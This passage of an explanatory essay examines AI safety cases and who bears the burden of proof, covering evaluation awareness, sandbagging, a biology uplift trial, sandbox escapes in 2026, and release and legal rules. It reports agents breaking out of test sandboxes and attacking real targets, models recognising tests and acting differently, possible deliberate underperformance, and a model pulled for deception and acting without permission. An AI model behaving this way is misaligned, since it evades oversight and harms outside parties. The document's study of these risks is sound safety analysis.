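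| The model does poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the capability in real use | Weak | Weak |

Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the evidence. In one, the model had to remove the traces of what it had done, and in the other, it had to get prohibited content past a monitor. A very stealthy model should have done better on both. The other three tests were harder to interpret. For example, a model might fail the long strategic task because it plans badly, and one test measured persuasion more than concealment. The reviewers report that current models in that test swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56% of the time.

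The eleven awareness tests provided less evidence than eleven independent tests would have. Nine of them required the model to notice the same thing, that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. Suppose a model with good situational awareness would miss this half the time. It would fail all nine tests only once in 512 attempts if they were independent, but half the time if they are really one test in nine versions.

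The bottom row of the table is weaker because the same result has more possible explanations. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without the capability does badly on the tests 95% of the time, while a model that could do these particular tasks does badly perhaps 10% of the time. A bad result is then about ten times as probable if the model can't do the tasks. But a model that could hide its actions in real use might still do badly half the time, because it needed tools or opportunities that the tests left out. A bad result is then only about twice as probable if the model lacks the capability in real use. The reviewers declined to publish figures of their own because the judgements were too subjective and the tests overlapped too much.

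The review also had limits. The reviewers reassessed DeepMind's published results without retesting the model. DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft at the end, but the reviewers saw no unpublished hazard analysis. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, and they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. They had also set out to show that the system was unsafe, which helps reviewers find faults but makes them poor judges of how much those faults matter. A more lenient standard may suit a research paper, but anyone who relies on the paper to deploy a model has to meet the deployment standard.

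### What testers may fail to bring out

A model's score depends partly on how skilfully testers draw out its capabilities, which researchers call elicitation. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that questions chosen because they brought out a capability well in one model could do little better than chance with another. Nobody could have predicted which models a fixed set of questions would suit. A model may also deliberately underperform on a test. DeepMind listed this possibility among its own defeaters, and the reviewers said DeepMind had not ruled it out.

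How much a clean test result shows also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose testers give a model 100 attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. A model with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 100 attempts about 37% of the time. At that rate, a user who runs the model on the task 1,000 times should expect about ten successes.

Even perfect elicitation measures only the system that was tested. After testing, companies add tools to a model, memory that lasts between sessions, and software that lets several copies work together. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had tested the model mainly on its own and in single sessions, so its tests would miss awareness that built up over many sessions. The Therac-25's manufacturer made a similar mistake when it reused software from an older machine.

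The company that adds the tools may be unable to close this gap. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot maker that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. The robot maker would benefit from a safety case for the model as a component, but according to the paper, developers do not currently supply one. Without one, it would have to guess which of its additions the developer's tests covered.

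### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than in use, as the funicular's mechanics might if they knew the date of an inspection.

Li and colleagues measured how well models can recognise tests when asked. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and showed them to 12 models. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the conversation seemed to serve a real need or to be an assessment. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. They then calculated the chance that a random transcript from a test would score higher than a random one from real use, which is 50% for a model that guesses.

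Scores ranged from 76% to 89%. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the subject of DeepMind's case, was among the lowest at 76%, still far above guessing. The transcripts did not come from DeepMind's tests, so this score doesn't establish that the model recognised those tests.

Some of this apparent skill could come from differences unrelated to testing. Every model judged real conversations written by Anthropic's Claude models as more like real use than those written by other models, and which model wrote a conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may differ from a company's private traffic. The questions themselves draw attention to testing, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model's answer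 to such a question does not show whether it had recognised the test during the original task.

Developers look for unprompted remarks by a model that it is being tested. The developer of a model called Beam had another AI model search Beam's responses for such remarks, and compared their rate in safety tests with their rate in real traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives similar rates except in tests of attempts to get round the model's safeguards. This comparison is a useful check on whether tests look artificial, but the report cautions that an absence of remarks is not itself evidence that a model is unaware of being tested.

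A model's silence about being tested is evidence that it is unaware of the test only to the extent that an aware model would have mentioned it. If an aware model would mention the test 80% of the time, silence is five times as probable from an unaware model as from an aware one. If it would do so 1% of the time, silence is almost no evidence of unawareness. Li and colleagues cite work by the evaluation company Apollo Research that found mention rates below 1% in models that don't write out their reasoning.

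### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. The evidence is mixed on how often recognising a test does change what a model does.

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that models from 13 families of developers changed their judgements when one added sentence told them they were being tested for alignment. For nine models, civilian victims replaced the chance of success as the most important factor. The added sentence is a much stronger cue than a careful tester would leave in, so the experiment provides little evidence about subtler ones.

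*SayDo* (2026) studied models controlling simulated robots on hazardous tasks. Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, it mentioned suspecting a test in 19% of cases that needed a single answer, but in only 6% of cases where the model controlled the robot step by step and saw the results. For one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of the episodes where it mentioned this suspicion were unsafe, compared with 39% of its other episodes.

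The suspicion may not have caused the safer behaviour. A scene that looks staged may also contain a more obvious hazard, which would make a model more careful whether or not it suspected a test. In one episode the model wrote that the right response in a test might be to refuse, then poured the liquid anyway. If suspicion did cause the whole difference, the true rate of unsafe behaviour in use would be 39%. The tests would understate it slightly, at 36%, if suspicion arose in a fifth of episodes, and seriously, at 24%, if it arose in every episode.

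Other results suggest that many models hardly change their behavior when they think they are being observed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues that compared how often 25 models complied with requests when they thought they were observed and when they thought they were not. The difference, called the compliance gap, exceeded 1% in only five models. Knecht and colleagues found that a model's statements about being tested had little effect on what it did.

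But averages over many models don't settle the question for a particular one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. That was a reasonable use of the burden of proof, since the evaluator could not say what good behaviour in that test would have meant. Li and colleagues suggest reporting how recognisable each test is alongside its results, which would at least let readers judge which results to discount.

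### The biology trial

Some harms depend on what a person can do with a model's help. Models score well on written biology tests, and people worry that they could help a novice make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in a real laboratory. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use the leading AI models and the internet, while 76 could use only the internet. The assessors did not know who was in which group.

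Four of the 77 AI users (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%). After seeing how few had finished, the researchers also fitted a statistical model that pooled results from all the tasks.

| Comparison | AI users' success rate ÷ the others' | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, analysed as planned | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core tasks, pooled analysis | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
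| A "typical" task, pooled analysis | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

All three intervals include both 1 (no effect) and 2 (AI doubles the success rate). At the top of the first interval, AI would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%.

The planned comparison depends on the nine people who finished, four of whom used AI. If AI made no difference, the chance of that split was about 24%. If AI doubled the chance of finishing, it was about 10%. Someone who initially considered those two possibilities equally likely should still think there is about a 29% chance that AI doubled the chance of finishing. If one more AI user and one fewer of the others had finished, the AI group would have been ahead.

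Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If AI had no effect and 6% of people finished, researchers would need around 1,500 participants for a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate. The trial therefore doesn't allow a critic to prove that the models help or a developer to prove that they don't.

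The trial did find some signs that AI helped. On the cell-growing task, 69% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. AI users were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but these are far from 21 separate results, because everyone who reaches a late step in a task has already passed the early ones. The pooled estimate of 1.42 allows for differences between people and tasks and still leaves about a 15% chance of no benefit. The researchers chose that analysis after the trial, so it is more useful for deciding what the next trial should test than for concluding whether AI helps.

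The trial also does not show the most help a novice could have got from those models. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped. But the trial did not test better training or specialised tools. It also left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make the real task harder.

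Most of the models dated from mid-2025, and two newer ones were added during the last four weeks. Evidence that these models helped would probably apply to better models too, but evidence that they didn't help is much weaker evidence about better models, which may overcome the obstacles. For example, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised models make far fewer such errors, and they warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

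The trial is still better evidence than a written test of what people can do in a laboratory, because written tests can overstate a danger as well as miss one. High scores on biology questions had led people to expect a large benefit from AI models, but both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

### Tests that reached the outside world

Testers who ask a model to do dangerous things usually run it in a sandbox, an isolated computer that limits what it can do, to keep it away from real targets. Several sandboxes failed in the summer of 2026.

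*OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how, in July, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The models were running as agents, which use tools to carry out many steps on their own. METR (2026), a research organisation that investigated the attack, found that roughly 1,200 agents had managed to communicate with one another when they should have been isolated. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test.

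Later that month, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its systems. It had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

A sandbox, like the funicular's backup brake, may go years without being needed. Its clean record may mean that earlier models never tried to get out or lacked the skill, or that an agent got out unnoticed. A few test runs can also easily miss a problem. If each of AISI's runs had the same 8% chance of an unsanctioned action, a series of ten would have shown none 43% of the time.

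Containment therefore needs its own demonstration. Testers could put a harmless target outside the sandbox, have skilled people try to reach it from inside, and see whether the monitors detect the attempts. They should also check what the staff do next, since in June OpenAI's monitor raised an alarm and the test continued. Staff who get many false alarms can't stop work for each one, which is a reason to measure how often they fail to act on a real one. OpenAI concluded that safeguards have to work as fast as the agents do.

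These incidents are also relevant to premise 1 of the inability argument. In April, DeepMind's reviewers had described a scenario in which a badly configured test sandbox lets an agent reach real systems. They judged the scenario moderately plausible and thought that stealth and situational awareness would help the agent but were not necessary. The summer's incidents involved other companies' models, so they are not evidence about what Gemini 2.5 Pro can do, but they make it harder to dismiss this route to harm as speculation.

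A model can also behave worse when it recognises a test, or wrongly thinks it has. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes a follow-up by AISI and Anthropic after Anthropic's Mythos 5 model attacked a real software project without success. In its reasoning, the model often treated real targets as simulated, and it continued even after repeated information that they were real. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. These figures apply to runs that have already reached that point, with the safeguards of Anthropic's public models switched off, so they are not the rate for ordinary use.

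### What a strong search is worth

Containment failed badly in AISI's test, but the test revealed a danger. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the behaviour was more severe than the institute had anticipated. A test that finds a dangerous capability is usually much more informative than one that doesn't. One genuine success proves that the model can do the task, however artificial the setting, while the model may fail for many reasons.

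A strong search that finds nothing is still evidence of safety, just as a pass in the thorough brake test was. If experts think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and their search would find it 80% of the time when present, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2%.

The developer has to justify the 80% with evidence beyond the test results. One method is to build a "model organism", a model trained to have a known property, and see whether testers find it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* applies this method to models that recognise a test without saying so. As with a fault planted in a spare brake, a planted property may be easier or harder to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Publishing the tests, as DeepMind did, also helps. If outsiders with different methods spend months trying to get a better result from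 the same model and can't, premise 2 becomes more believable.

Clean test results support confidence only in the model that was tested. DeepMind sets its alert thresholds low enough that, if a model stays below them, DeepMind can assume that models developed before the next round of tests will also stay below the critical level. This assumption is risky for situational awareness, which developers are working to improve because a model that understands its circumstances is more useful. The reviewers wanted the safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

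## Who has to show what before an AI model is released

The biology trial's results were consistent both with the model giving novices no help and with it doubling their chance of success. A developer with results like these still has to decide whether to release the model. The developer could restrict the model only if someone shows that it is dangerous, add safeguards whenever the developer cannot rule out the danger, or hold the model back until someone shows that it is safe.

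| Release rule | Tests show the danger | Tests are inconclusive | Tests rule the danger out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict only when danger is shown | Restrict or withhold | Release freely | Release freely |
| Add safeguards when danger can't be ruled out | Add safeguards or withhold | Release with safeguards | Release freely |
| Release only when safety is shown | Withhold, unless safeguards are shown to be enough | Withhold | Release freely |

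The rules differ most when the tests are inconclusive. Suppose a model is worth 100 units to its users, but would cause 1,000 units of expected harm if it has a dangerous capability. If the only choices are to release it freely or withhold it, the threshold formula gives release as the better choice when the chance of the capability, p, is below 10%. Now add safeguards that reduce the model's value to users by 5 units and prevent 80% of the harm. Free release is worth 100 − 1,000p, release with safeguards is worth 95 − 200p, and withholding is worth zero. Release with safeguards is then the best choice for any p between about 0.6% and 47.5%.

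That wide range explains why developers find safeguards attractive when they are unsure. But if safeguards prevent only 10% of the harm, they are the best choice only between 5% and about 10.6%. A developer who adds safeguards has to show what harm they can prevent instead of showing what the model can't do.

### Decisions made because danger could not be ruled out

Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a promise that leading developers had begun to make: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if necessary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies, most of which set thresholds of this kind. Such a promise doesn't settle what to do when it is unclear whether a model has X.

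In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4 needed the safeguards its policy called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do so, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models, so it activated the safeguards. They made the model harder to steal and blocked some requests about such weapons.

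OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a model that can use a web browser and a terminal (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this, but treated it as High. According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards included refusing suspicious prompts and sending flagged requests to experts.

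Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that the agent answered four of ten questions correctly on one biology test, where an earlier model had scored 1.5. This result is suggestive, but ten questions are too few to measure the agent's ability precisely. If they were a random sample from a larger set, four correct answers would be compatible with a true score on that set of anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

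*Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. OpenAI had taken on the burden of producing safeguards, and it later treated its gpt-5-thinking model the same way. But a critical analysis of the system card, *ChatGPT Agent*, said that OpenAI's standard for protecting such a model from theft was vague and that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it. Outsiders therefore had no good way to tell whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

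### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reached the same kind of conclusion about its highest risk level, "Critical", in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026). One way for a model to be Critical in cybersecurity is to find unknown flaws of all severities in many well-defended real systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help. OpenAI said it could not rule this out for its unreleased model Astra, and it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened security controls.

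The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped some work and continued the rest under stricter controls. Whether this satisfied its own rule depends on whether "cannot rule out" triggers the halt and whether the new controls were good enough, both of which OpenAI judged itself.

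On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI also built a test from 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra discovered and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

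After these results, OpenAI could no longer use an inability argument. In 2025 the Preparedness Framework said that, until then, OpenAI had been confident its models were safe to deploy because of the models' limitations. The case for releasing Astra depended instead on the model's safeguards and its tendency to stay within its instructions.

OpenAI's evidence for the safeguards included attempts to trick the model into helping with prohibited cyber work. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried twenty times would get past the refusals at least once about 83% of the time. The attacker would still have to avoid the separate classifiers and account checks, so the system's safety depends on how often all the layers fail together.

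OpenAI also gave the models very hard tasks and left other systems exposed, to see whether the models would attack those systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The more tests OpenAI ran, the lower the attack rate that Astra's result supports. The result applies outside the tests only if recognising a test did not make Astra behave better.

OpenAI judged the remaining risk low enough for release, but at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

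### Safety cases before training

Rules about release don't protect people from harm a model causes during training or testing, such as the attack OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face in July. After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards good results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements.

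OpenAI also adopted a rule for its monitoring staff that puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. If a likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers an alert, the staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, unlike the staff who let the test continue in June.

On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a broader requirement, that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced). Ideally these would be full safety cases, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the recommended measures. Developers would check training data for tasks that reward cheating,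 track how often models recognise tests, and block progress beyond set limits. They would also have advanced models attack the sandboxes, keep records that nobody can alter, and pause a run automatically after a serious alert. The guidelines do not cover deployment.

Before OpenAI's proposal, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Affirmative safety* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues argued that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that their activities keep risks below thresholds set by regulators. OpenAI's proposal requires developers to write the argument down but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. It therefore creates something like a burden of production, with no outside judge whom the developer has to persuade.

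OpenAI has since put part of the proposal into practice. According to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, its chief executive Sam Altman said in September that the company already wrote safety cases before reinforcement learning runs it expected to raise capabilities significantly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that a model needs a safety review to advance from research to internal use, and from there to public release. It also says that frontier training should have no live internet access.

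In September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. It is reassuring that OpenAI acted on bad results, but the decision doesn't show what the company does with inconclusive ones. A developer that restricted models only when tests showed danger might also have withheld this one.

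### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Since 2023, Anthropic's policy had committed the company to pausing if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment for cases in which Anthropic has no significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's main reason was that if one careful developer paused, the world could become less safe. Developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also said that its tests were often inconclusive near the thresholds, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone.

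Suppose a rival will release an equally dangerous model a month later, even if Anthropic pauses. Pausing then delays the danger to the public by only a month, while Anthropic loses customers and influence. But every developer can make this argument against pausing, and if they all act on it, nobody pauses. The argument also depends on the developer's own prediction about its rivals, and the developer has an incentive to overestimate how likely they are to release. The argument supports a rule that binds all developers more than it supports having no rule.

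OpenAI has used the same competitive problem to argue for shared rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, the company said that its September pause had come at "a real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether other companies met comparable standards. It proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. A company can also still pause after dropping a commitment to do so. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic had decided to delay the first stage of training new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it said was unrelated to any safety incident. A commitment, however, lets outsiders predict the pause and complain if it doesn't happen.

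### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, mostly creates reporting duties. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must normally report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but does not require an outside audit or proof that a model is safe. A developer could truthfully report inconclusive tests and still release the model, unless its own framework prohibited this.

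The duty to follow the framework still makes a company's voluntary promises enforceable. If a company promises to add safeguards whenever it can't rule out a danger, California can penalise it for not adding them. But the company can weaken the promise as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The legislature's original bill would also have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban. Even under the ban, the state would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable.

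The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk as well as report it. The Act presumes that a model is powerful enough to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission will reject an argument without enough support, so the developer bears the burden of proof. Developers of these models must also report serious incidents, protect the models from theft, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave.

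Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories agree to set criteria for acceptable risk, proceed only if they find that a model meets them, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They also agree to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. METR (2025) has published an example framework based on the code, with sections on outside assessors and incident response.

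The code comes close to requiring a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it, but the developer decides whether it has met its own criteria. The Commission doesn't have to approve the report before release. It can later order the developer to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", which puts the burden of proof back on the regulator. An offshore operator, by contrast, may not start work until the authority has accepted its safety case.

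OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework explaining how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements. The company says that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. If so, it could relax those practices without breaking the law.

### Risk compared with what already exists

Some critics of precautionary restrictions want evidence of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and older software. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which covers models that anyone can download. They found that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of these models, and set out steps for assessing it, including an assessment of existing threats and defences.

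This is a sound way to define the harm. If terrorists would have a 1% chance of success with existing tools and a 1.1% chance with the model, withholding the model can remove only the extra 0.1 percentage points. Developers have accepted much of this reasoning. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company tracks a risk only if it meets several conditions, including being "net new".

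The choice of baseline can undermine the comparison. If every new model raises the risk by 10% over the one before, each step looks small, but ten steps multiply the risk by about 2.6. NASA's managers made a similar mistake when they compared each foam strike with the ones they had already accepted. OpenAI partly avoids this by fixing the baseline for biology at the tools available in 2021. But its framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. It can do this only if the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change, and its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's.

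A baseline may also be poorly understood. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI systems replace people or software that nobody ever formally certified. In those cases, a developer can show that the new system is "no worse than baseline" and still know little about how safe either one is.

The marginal-risk argument leaves open who should have to measure the difference. Critics could have to show that a model adds risk, or the developer could have to show that it doesn't, as the FDA required of diabetes drug makers. The biology trial compared AI with the internet but was far too small to settle whether AI added risk. If a regulator waits for critics to prove marginal risk, inconclusive studies like this one will leave the model unrestricted. The Preparedness Framework notes that significant safeguards may be needed against harms "that have never been realized".

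### The price of waiting

Caution has drawbacks for the public as well as for the developer. If Astra can find unknown flaws in software, it can help defenders repair them, and every week of restricted access leaves some of those flaws unrepaired. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and the company's stricter security has delayed research.

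The benefit lost by delaying a release depends on the length of the delay. If a model would bring 1,200 units of benefit in a year, a month's delay loses about 100 of them. A developer who counts the model's whole value as lost during a short test exaggerates the case against testing. But people who die or lose their savings during that month get nothing from a later release, and a requirement that nobody can meet would delay the benefits indefinitely.

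The most serious problem with requiring proof of safety now is that developers may not be able to provide it. OpenAI accepts that safety cases for AI can't yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new capabilities emerge unpredictably. Mowshowitz says that nobody knows how to write a full safety case for training a new frontier model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate about such cases as "nascent". A regulator who demanded a full safety case today might in effect ban frontier training, even if the demand looked like a paperwork requirement.

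Supporters could reply that if nobody can show a model is safe, that is a reason to worry about the model and not only about the rule. Barrett and colleagues suggest that it may be useful in itself to know that we cannot understand highly advanced AI. The reply is persuasive when failure could be catastrophic and irreversible. It is weaker for a small improvement to a widely used model, where a mistake would probably do limited harm and a delay would also do harm.

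A developer can also reduce what it needs to prove. It may be unable to show that a model would behave well with access to the internet, but it could give good evidence that the model can't reach the internet from a particular sandbox. It can then run a short stage of training, study the results and make a new case for the next stage. This has the same weakness as the staged growth of a vehicle fleet, since the first stages still depend on judgement. The approach also works only while the model stays contained, so it can't replace a case for release.

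In Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI says developers should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones without people, "unless and until it can be done safely". For existing systems, OpenAI says it will slow or stop when going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk. The first statement requires safety to be shown before work starts, while the second could be read as letting work continue until someone shows that it is dangerous.

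### Who judges when the developer writes the case

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders may reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. The September proposal for training would require approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Mowshowitz points out that all three are senior managers. He would add the board and some technical staff, so that approval does not depend on one level of the company.

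Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that companies still did much of the testing internally. They have good reasons to do some of it, since they know their models best and can fix problems during training, but they also benefit from a favourable result. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, argued that developers should be accountable for false negatives, where they wrongly rate a dangerous model as safe. Without some penalty, a developer loses sales by being too cautious, while other people bear much of the harm if it isn't cautious enough.

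Outsiders also need access to whatever the developer measures. OpenAI wants to base shared thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has published its own figures. InfoCom reports that outsiders can't verify these figures because they depend on the company's internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make its model much more capable without crossing a perplexity threshold. The proposal does not settle who would enforce the thresholds or what role governments would have.

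Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check safety cases before approval, and that a registry keep the approved versions. These reviewers would need expertise that is scarce outside AI companies, and might come to depend on the companies for staff or fees. Mowshowitz writes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027. A body like this could stop careful developers from falling behind careless ones, but if the companies control it, they will still be judging themselves.

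An independent judge also needs to understand the safety case. Barrett and colleagues warn that a well-written case may no longer be evidence that anyone understands the risk, because people work under time pressure and AI can produce a coherent argument for them. They want the decision-maker to show that she can explain the case, predict what would happen if conditions changed, challenge its assumptions and revise it, and to state what she doesn't understand. They have designed tests for this but haven't yet tried them on real decision-makers.
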